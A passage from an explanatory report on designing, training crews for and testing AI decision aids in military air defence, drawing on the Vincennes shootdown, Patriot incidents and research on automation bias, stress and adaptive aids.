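The TADMUS evidence panel also explained the label, but it included the evidence against it. Hutchins and colleagues expected this to counter the tendency to look only for supporting evidence. Their expectation is reasonable, but no experiment tested the panel by itself.

### Forced pauses and questions

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. These measures reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The measures mainly helped people who enjoy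 effortful thinking.

None of those people was tired or in danger. The measures work by making people think harder, and a stressed operator may not have the working memory to do so. They also take time, which matters more in some jobs than in others. A 30-second wait on each of the warship's 59 monthly alarms would add up to about half an hour a month. If an operator had only a minute left to decide about a single aircraft, the same wait would use half of it.

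If people have to confirm everything, they start confirming out of habit. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who dismisses most alerts may dismiss an important one too.

Forcing operators to answer a question therefore makes most sense just before an irreversible action, and the question should be specific. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked students to evaluate research on the death penalty. Telling the students to be fair did little to reduce their bias. It fell much more when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. A crew about to fire might likewise benefit more from being asked "What would this look like if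 it were an airliner?" than "Are you sure?"

### Source, age and disagreement

A display that combines many reports into one symbol saves the operator work but hides how good the reports are. A small mark beside each item could show its source and age, which might have exposed the old IFF data aboard the Gettysburg.

The second TADMUS display showed how long ago an alert had occurred rather than the clock time, because that was what officers wanted to know. This means they don't have to calculate it, and it avoids the kind of confusion between clocks that may have misled the sailor checking the flight schedule aboard the Vincennes.

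Designers can show uncertainty in the symbol itself. Finger and Bisantz (2002) had people classify radar contacts as friendly or hostile, using icons that became more blurred as the identification became less certain. People who saw only the blurred icons did at least as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities. Blurring takes no extra space, though an operator could mistake it for a poor screen.

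The most valuable mark may be a count of independent sources. If the software had recorded where each report came from, the captain could see at once from a label reading "3 reports, 1 source" that the second and third reports of a descent only repeated the first. The National Research Council panel went further and wanted a second source to confirm critical information, ideally one that did not depend on technology.

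The display should also show when sensors disagree. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) note in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust when an AI's advice conflicts with other sources. They can't do so if the software has already chosen one reading and shows only that. The display should name the readings that differ, such as "radar climbing, data link descending". It shouldn't label the difference as deception, since most disagreements have ordinary causes.

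These marks add clutter, and a frightened operator is likely to miss the small ones. Unchecked symbols still need their own mark, because if a display marks only problems, the operator will take an unmarked symbol to mean that somebody has checked it. Staff at Central Command reportedly made a similar assumption when they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

Making data easier to reach can also remove a chance to catch errors. On the TADMUS prototype, an officer could move the cursor over a coloured square and read what the electronic-warfare operator would have told him, including the type of radar, the aircraft that carries it and its usual missile. Hutchins and colleagues count it as an advantage that the two no longer needed to talk. This saves time, but when the officer asks in person, the operator also has a chance to say that the reading looks odd.

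### Aids that adapt to the operator's state

All the choices so far give every operator the same display, whether rested or overwhelmed. An adaptive aid changes what it shows or does according to the operator's condition. The National Research Council panel described an early proposal by Hancock and Chignell for an interface that would use signals from both the equipment and the person to decide who should do which part of a task. The panel also wanted squad leaders to see which of their soldiers were becoming overloaded.

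The aid works in a loop:

1. Sensors record the operator's heartbeat, sweating, eye movements, pupil size or the electrical activity of the brain.
2. Software removes interference and calculates features, such as how much the time between heartbeats varies.
3. A classifier, usually trained on earlier recordings, turns those features into an estimate such as "overloaded".
4. A rule decides what to change. The aid might hold back routine messages, highlight one instrument or take over a task.
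5. The sensors then pick up the operator's response, and the loop starts again.

In one of the best-known demonstrations of help triggered by workload, Wilson and Russell (2007) had volunteers manage several simulated drones while searching radar images for targets. A neural network trained on each person's own brain, heart and eye signals estimated their workload. When the estimate was high, the system slowed the drones to give the person more time. People performed better with this help than with no help or with the same help at random times. Slower drones would make the task easier at any time, so the comparison with random help was needed to test whether the timing mattered.

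Aricò and colleagues (2016) tested 12 participants at France's civil aviation school in a realistic air traffic control simulator, using their brain signals to switch automation on and off. The automation reduced workload at busy times and improved performance. The test was small, and the participants sat at a console and faced no threat.

More recent military work proposes designs that the evidence does not yet support. Oregon State University's *Research tackles human-AI teaming for critical decision-making* (2025) describes a project for Black Hawk helicopter pilots in which software would estimate workload within seconds and display simplified instructions through augmented-reality goggles, but it gives no test results.

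*Emotion-Aware Cognitive Load Management in Human-AI Teaming for Defense Operations* (Margondai, Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adaptive AI cut the share of time 100 simulated operators spent overloaded from 33.3% to 26.2%. The operators' heart and sweat data came from recordings of car drivers, their brain data were invented, and the researchers had not validated the classifier. The researchers also made an operator's chance of calming down depend partly on whether the adaptive AI was switched on. The result therefore reflects their assumptions about operators and is not evidence that real operators would benefit.

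### Where adaptive aids go wrong

Physiological signals are ambiguous. Fear raises heart rate, but so do heat, caffeine and running up a ladder. Johnston and colleagues planned to estimate a tactical action officer's workload from his pupil size, recorded 250 times a second. But pupils also shrink in bright light, so a screen that lights up with new tracks could make an overloaded officer look calmer. In the US Army report *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) recommend combining several signals, partly because different measures of the same state don't always agree. They also warn that classifiers which learn entirely from data need many labelled examples, which are hard to collect in military operations, and that it can be hard to see why such a classifier reached its answer.

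Movement makes the recordings worse. Muscles in the jaw and neck produce electrical signals that can swamp those from the brain, so an operator's brain activity is hard to measure while they are shouting a warning.

Some common measures of heart-rate variability can also be too slow, because they need minutes of data. Margondai and colleagues calculated theirs over three-minute windows. An aircraft one minute away would pass overhead before such a window ended.

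Even a fairly accurate classifier will also raise mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 5% of a watch and the classifier is right 83% of the time in either state, roughly the accuracy achieved in one study cited by Margondai and colleagues. In 100 minutes, it would correctly detect overload for about four minutes and wrongly report it for about 16. When the display changed in response, the operator would be coping well about four times out of five.

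Overload tends to peak when several tracks need decisions, so an aid that changes the display in response to overload may do so at a bad time. By then the operator has learned where everything is on the screen. If the aid hides half the tracks to reduce clutter, it may hide the one that matters, and the operator has to work out what changed as the aircraft approaches. If the change does help, the operator's signals settle, the aid restores the full display, and the overload returns.

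*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes that support should increase in predefined, reversible steps instead of switching abruptly, except when harm is so close that the aid must act at once. This seems sensible, but it is a proposition for researchers to test.

Much of the benefit may be available without body sensors. Software already has data on how many tracks are on the screen, how many need action and how long the operator has been on watch. It could hold back routine messages whenever those numbers are high. As the National Research Council panel recommended, commanders can also reduce the load in advance by moving work from the engagement to the hours before or after it.

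### One aircraft and sixty seconds

Suppose an unknown aircraft has taken off from an airport that airliners share with an air force, and a ship's captain has 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. At 800 kilometres an hour, the aircraft will cover about 13 kilometres in that time. It sends a civil IFF code and does not answer the radio. The ship has also received one military reply from roughly the same direction.

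The crew should do some of the work before the watch begins, so that the software already holds the flight schedule in the ship's own time, the limits of the civil corridor and a list of friendly aircraft still in the air. The timings below are illustrative and would need testing with real crews.

| Seconds left | What the display shows | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | An amber alert and a plot of height against distance | One operator reads the track with the aid's label hidden; another sees the label |
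| 45 | Evidence for and against "hostile", with sources and ages | The tactical action officer compares the two readings and asks another ship for its view |
| 30 | One suggested check | The crew makes the check and watches the response |
| 15 | One question: what would this look like if it were an airliner? | The captain answers it aloud and decides |

The height plot comes first because it takes about a second to read and the crew doesn't have to remember anything. It should keep following the aircraft even if the data link changes its track number, and show the old number beside the new one. The evidence list would mark the military reply as a single one that may belong to an aircraft on the ground. Without that mark, the reply would look as reliable as the civil code.

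The suggested check should help distinguish a fighter from an airliner. Calling on the air traffic control frequency is a good choice if the pilot is likely to be using it. Carlson's missile-radar test aboard the Sides is another, although it could provoke a real fighter.

Several features from the earlier experiments don't suit a decision that has to be made in a minute. Operators have no time for a compulsory wait or a paragraph of explanation. A percentage would mislead them unless somebody had corrected it for the number of airliners in the strait. The layout should stay fixed even if the operators' heart rates change. Routine messages about other tracks can wait, as long as alerts about new threats still get through.

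If the two operators still disagree with 15 seconds left, no display can resolve the disagreement. The captain needs rules, set before the watch, for how much evidence to require before firing near a civil air route. The rules might let him fire on a probable match during a confirmed attack when no airliners are flying, but on an ordinary morning beside a shared airport, they should require more than a missing radio reply and a code that could have come from another aircraft.

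## Training crews and testing systems under stress

A crew can agree on sensible rules before a watch and still fail to apply them in battle. The crew of the Vincennes had trained with Aegis for a year before it shot down Flight 655. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* (1988), the crew's drills included a hostile aircraft approaching among airliners. The crew had therefore practised a problem close to the one it later got wrong, but never under the pressure of real combat.

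### Practice under rising stress

Stress inoculation training began in the early 1970s as a treatment for phobias. A trainer explains how stress affects people and teaches ways to cope with it, such as relaxation. Trainees then practice these methods in conditions that get steadily closer to the real task.

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 people. Stress inoculation training greatly reduced anxiety about the task (a correlation of 0.51) but improved performance less (0.30). A correlation of 0.30 means that a trained person would do better than an untrained one about 67 times in 100. The performance result comes from 11 comparisons, only one of them outside a laboratory, and many of the studies dealt with fears such as taking exams or speaking in public.

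Performance improved more in studies where trainees acted out the stressful situation (0.48) than in those where they only imagined it (0.16). Anxiety about the task, however, fell more in the studies where they imagined it (0.61) than in those where they acted it out (0.27). A trainer who judged a course by how nervous people felt afterwards might therefore choose the method that improved performance less.

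The benefit to performance also shrank as groups grew. Saunders and colleagues estimated it, on a scale close to the correlation, as 0.689 minus 0.046 for each trainee. That gives about 0.46 for a group of five, 0.23 for ten and nothing for 15. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on eleven comparisons, but a single class for all of the roughly 35 people who worked in the Vincennes's combat information centre would probably have done little to improve performance.

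Armed forces are most interested in the final stage, in which trainees practise under gradually increasing stress. Saunders and colleagues could not examine this stage because so few of the studies included it.

Later experiments with police officers fill part of this gap. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 officers practise shooting, some of them against an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges. Before training, the threat of being hit made all the officers less accurate. After training, it no longer reduced accuracy among those who had practised under threat, and the benefit was still there four months later. But in *Persistence of threat-induced errors in police officers' shooting decisions* (2015), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans found that practice did not eliminate officers' mistakes about whether to shoot when under threat.

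Practice may steady an officer's aim, but it may not make hesitating any less dangerous. Similarly, a ship's crew might learn to operate its consoles calmly under attack but still fire on too little evidence.

### Practice in speaking up

If one person is too ready to fire, someone else in the crew can correct this, but only by speaking up. Commander Carlson thought that Flight 655 was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, and the Navy found a similar lack of "forceful backup" aboard the Gettysburg.

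A lecture on the duty to speak up does little by itself. Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker (1996) found in *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* that trainees needed practice and feedback to become more assertive with their teammates.

The TADMUS researchers and their successors also changed how teams are debriefed after an exercise. Usually an instructor goes through the events in order and tells the team what it did wrong. In guided team self-correction, the team looks for its own examples, good and bad, under headings such as information exchange and mutual support. Researchers tested this in two studies, the first with 25 US Navy command-and-control teams and the second with 13. In the first, teams that used self-correction gained a more accurate understanding of teamwork than teams with the usual debriefing. In the second, they worked together better and got better results.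 The participants were real Navy teams, but the samples were small and nobody's life was at risk in the exercises.

Training can also change how people share information during an engagement. In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) taught teams to adjust how they coordinated as stress rose, partly by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved and outperformed untrained ones.

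Captains can make it easier for operators to report contrary readings by including their own doubts when they update the crew. An operator who disagrees with "F-14 inbound" has to contradict the captain, but if the captain says "probably an F-14, but the civil code doesn't fit", the operator can respond to a doubt the captain has already raised. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) describe a course that taught team leaders to give updates of this kind, which they were still testing when they wrote.

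Some current courses have not produced this sort of evidence. *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017) describes a Royal Australian Air Force course that uses Vincennes and other disasters to prepare new intelligence officers and airmen to step in when a decision is going wrong. The organisers don't assess the trainees, so that they can make mistakes without penalty. This is a good reason not to grade individuals, but the air force could still check whether trained groups raise more well-founded objections in later exercises.

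### Arguing against one's own account

People speak up only about errors they have noticed. Cohen and colleagues drew on interviews with naval officers about real incidents to develop a method for finding weak points in a plausible account.

In one incident, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran. It flew low and did not answer IFF, as an attacker might, but it was slow. The officer in charge of air defence made himself explain how a slow aircraft could still be attacking. It might be searching for the ship by eye, but it was flying too straight for that. It might have the ship's position from shore, but it was not heading directly for the ship. It might be searching by radar, but it was emitting no signals. The only explanation left was that the pilot meant to fire blind. The officer held his fire and pointed a missile radar at the aircraft, which promptly switched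 on its IFF and sent a friendly reply.

To practise this in training, the instructor tells the officers that an infallible crystal ball shows their conclusion is wrong, and asks them to explain how the evidence could still be true. The instructor then says the crystal ball has ruled out that explanation too, and they must find another. Each explanation reveals an assumption they had not realised they were making. The officers also learn to use the exercise only when delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or unclear.

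Cohen and colleagues tested the training on two groups of officers in simulated air-defence scenarios. At the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, 40 officers received 90 minutes of the training, while 20 others had a lecture and discussion on other subjects. At the Naval Postgraduate School, 35 officers from all four services trained over two sessions, with no comparison group.

| Measure | Surface warfare school: untrained, then trained | Postgraduate school: before, then after |
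|---|---|---|
| Items of conflicting evidence found at each pause | 0.9, 1.4 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Agreed with the expert, in the better scenario | 43%, 77% | 60%, 81% |
| Agreed with the expert, in the other scenario | No change | No change |

The gains in the second row are large, but in each study they appeared in only one of the two scenarios. The expert was the retired officer who had written the scenarios. At the postgraduate school, the gain was statistically significant at only the first of three pauses.

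In the surface warfare school's better scenario, the aircraft could have been on a search-and-rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Trained officers were less likely to call it hostile. They may have become better at telling a rescue mission from an attack, or just more reluctant to call any aircraft hostile, which happened to be right in this scenario. Cohen and colleagues do not report hits and false alarms, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. Pausing the scenario to ask officers for conflicting evidence also gave them a prompt and time to think that they would not have in combat.

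### What to teach about an AI aid

The Patriot crews' drills before 2003 had not prepared them for the software's mistakes. An accurate aid makes so few mistakes that a crew may never see one on duty, so trainers have to simulate mistakes in drills.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but even they did not check everything they should have.

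If the aid fails in every exercise, the crew will learn to ignore it. A trainer should include many tracks on which the aid is right, and mark people down for rejecting good advice as well as for accepting bad advice.

Crews also need to know the conditions in which an aid performs worse. An operator can't judge how much to discount its labels from a general warning that it has trouble in fog. Operators would judge this better after working through recorded tracks from fog, jamming and known decoys, and learning the true identity after each one. Explanations alone aren't enough, since they raised undeserved trust in Dzindolet's experiments.

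The third part of the training is practice without the aid. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reported a test of 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Identifying a track is much closer to these mental tasks than to handling the controls.

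AI may also weaken doctors' skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so changes in patients or workloads could also explain the fall. If lost skill was the cause, the loss happened within months.

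A navy could guard against this with short, scored sessions on recorded tracks, without having to switch off a useful aid on a real watch. No one knows how often crews would need these sessions. The West Point results can't show whether training helped, and no published trial appears to have tested any of these three kinds of practice on military operators using an AI aid.

### Why test results can flatter a system

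Equipment tests also omit some of the conditions that crews should train for. *Weapons Testing* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, came out three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown. It reviewed the Pentagon's tests of six weapon systems, including the Aegis air-defence equipment for a new class of destroyer.

In *Weapons Testing*, her testimony to Congress on the review, Chelimsky (1988) described significant shortcomings in how realistically testers had stressed the equipment in all six cases and the people in five. Some tests used "golden crews" with unusual skill or experience. Testers left out jamming or used too little, and chose targets that were slower or hotter than an enemy's would be. Crews knew the test range and sometimes had warning of what was coming. In one test, crews telephoned someone at the target to find out the weather there.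 Chelimsky concluded that performance estimates tended to be too high, but accepted that safety and cost made some limits on realism unavoidable.

In her public testimony, she did not name the five systems whose crews faced too little stress. Denny Smith, a congressman who had requested the review, told the Los Angeles Times that the crews of Aegis ships had "never been stressed realistically during operational tests". GAO had also warned in an earlier report that Aegis and Patriot would enter service without fully showing what they could do in combat-like conditions. At the time, testers had no simulator for some enemy jammers.

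A harder test might have exposed the problems with the track numbers and the altitude display, though none of this shows that it would have saved Flight 655.

An AI aid can do well in an easy test and then make its users less accurate in a war. Suppose operators are right on 85% of tracks without an aid. With the aid, they are right on 96% of the tracks it gets right and 50% of the tracks it gets wrong.

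| Share of tracks the aid gets wrong | Operators without the aid | Operators with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, with honest data | 85% | 93.7% |
| 40%, with an enemy using decoys | 85% | 77.6% |

The operators and the software are the same in both rows. The figures are invented and based on the generous assumption that the decoys fool only the aid. Fatigue could lower the last figure further by making operators worse at catching the aid's errors.

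### A test with 16 conditions

A buyer can find out whether this would happen by varying four things in one test: whether operators see the aid's label, whether they are rested or tired, whether the data are genuine or deceptive, and whether the aid is right or wrong. Each has two settings, so the test has 16 conditions.

Even when the operator can't see the aid, the software can label every track in the background, so testers know which tracks it would have got wrong.

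| Operators and data | Label shown, right | Label shown, wrong | Label hidden, right | Label hidden, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, honest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rested, deceptive | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Tired, honest | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Tired, deceptive | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Hiding the aid's labels in some conditions makes it possible to measure how much operators rely on them. Suppose the aid wrongly labels some harmless tracks hostile, and operators who see those labels in condition 2 call 40% of the tracks hostile. If operators in condition 4 call 25% of such tracks hostile without seeing the label, the tracks are hard to judge even without it, and the label accounts for only 15 of the 40 percentage points. Comparing conditions 1 and 3 similarly shows how much a correct label helps.

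Testers should record hits, false alarms, decision times and reliance separately. A single accuracy score could hide a shift in the decision criterion, or the fact that a more accurate crew takes 90 seconds to decide when it will have only 60. To measure both hits and false alarms, every condition needs hostile and harmless tracks, which makes 32 groups of tracks.

Testers need about 96 independent judgements in each group to estimate an error rate to within 10 percentage points. Judgements by the same operator resemble one another, so testers would need more than 96, perhaps 163 if each operator judges eight tracks in each group and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1. That would take 21 operators, each judging 256 tracks. At 30 seconds a track, each operator would work for a little over two hours, split between a rested session and a tired one. The test would estimate differences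 between conditions less precisely than the individual rates, but it is feasible.

Unfortunately, the aid in such a test would be wrong half the time and half the tracks would be hostile, so operators would soon stop trusting it. At realistic rates, with one track in 100 hostile and the aid wrong on one in 20, the aid would miss an attacker once in 2,000 tracks. Collecting even 96 of these misses would take 192,000 tracks. Testers would need that many with the label shown and again with it hidden, for each of the four rows in the table, or about 1.5 million tracks and 12,800 hours of judging in total.

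No test with people can be large enough to measure very rare errors. If a crew makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Patriot's two friendly-fire incidents in 2003 amounted to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. To show that a new system did better, a test would need about 60,000 sorties without a mistake.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by running the software alone on hundreds of thousands of recorded tracks to count its rare errors, and using crews only to measure how often they catch those errors. If the software labels one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, and tired crews accept 30% of those wrong labels, together they will misidentify about three friendly aircraft in 10,000. The real figure may be higher because people check less when errors are rare. A few long, quiet watches, each with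 a single planted error, would help testers estimate how much higher.

### What armed forces require and what they have cut

American rules already require some of this for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires training that helps operators and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions, and testing against adversaries who adapt. It does not specify how many errors a crew must see in training or require testing with tired operators.

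Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies the principle that people who work with an AI system must have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs. That leaves each programme to decide what understanding is appropriate and how to check that people have it.

The United States has since shrunk the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created it in 1983 because members feared that the services were not testing weapons realistically. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, and the law still requires operational testing before major weapons go into full production. A separate office also did not guarantee accurate reporting,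 since GAO found in 1988 that its reports to Congress made both the tests and the weapons look better than the evidence justified. But a smaller staff will find it harder to challenge a service that tests a decision aid only with rested crews and accurate data.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further in the same direction. It treats testing and evaluation as an obstacle to fielding AI quickly, and lets a board waive requirements not set by law. The argument for this is that slow testing leaves crews without a useful aid in the meantime. But a two-hour session for each of 21 operators would not delay a programme by much, and it could reveal whether tired crews catch the aid's mistakes.

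*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on AI targeting that September said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Commands could test their own approvers by planting known errors in practice target lists and counting how many the approvers reject.
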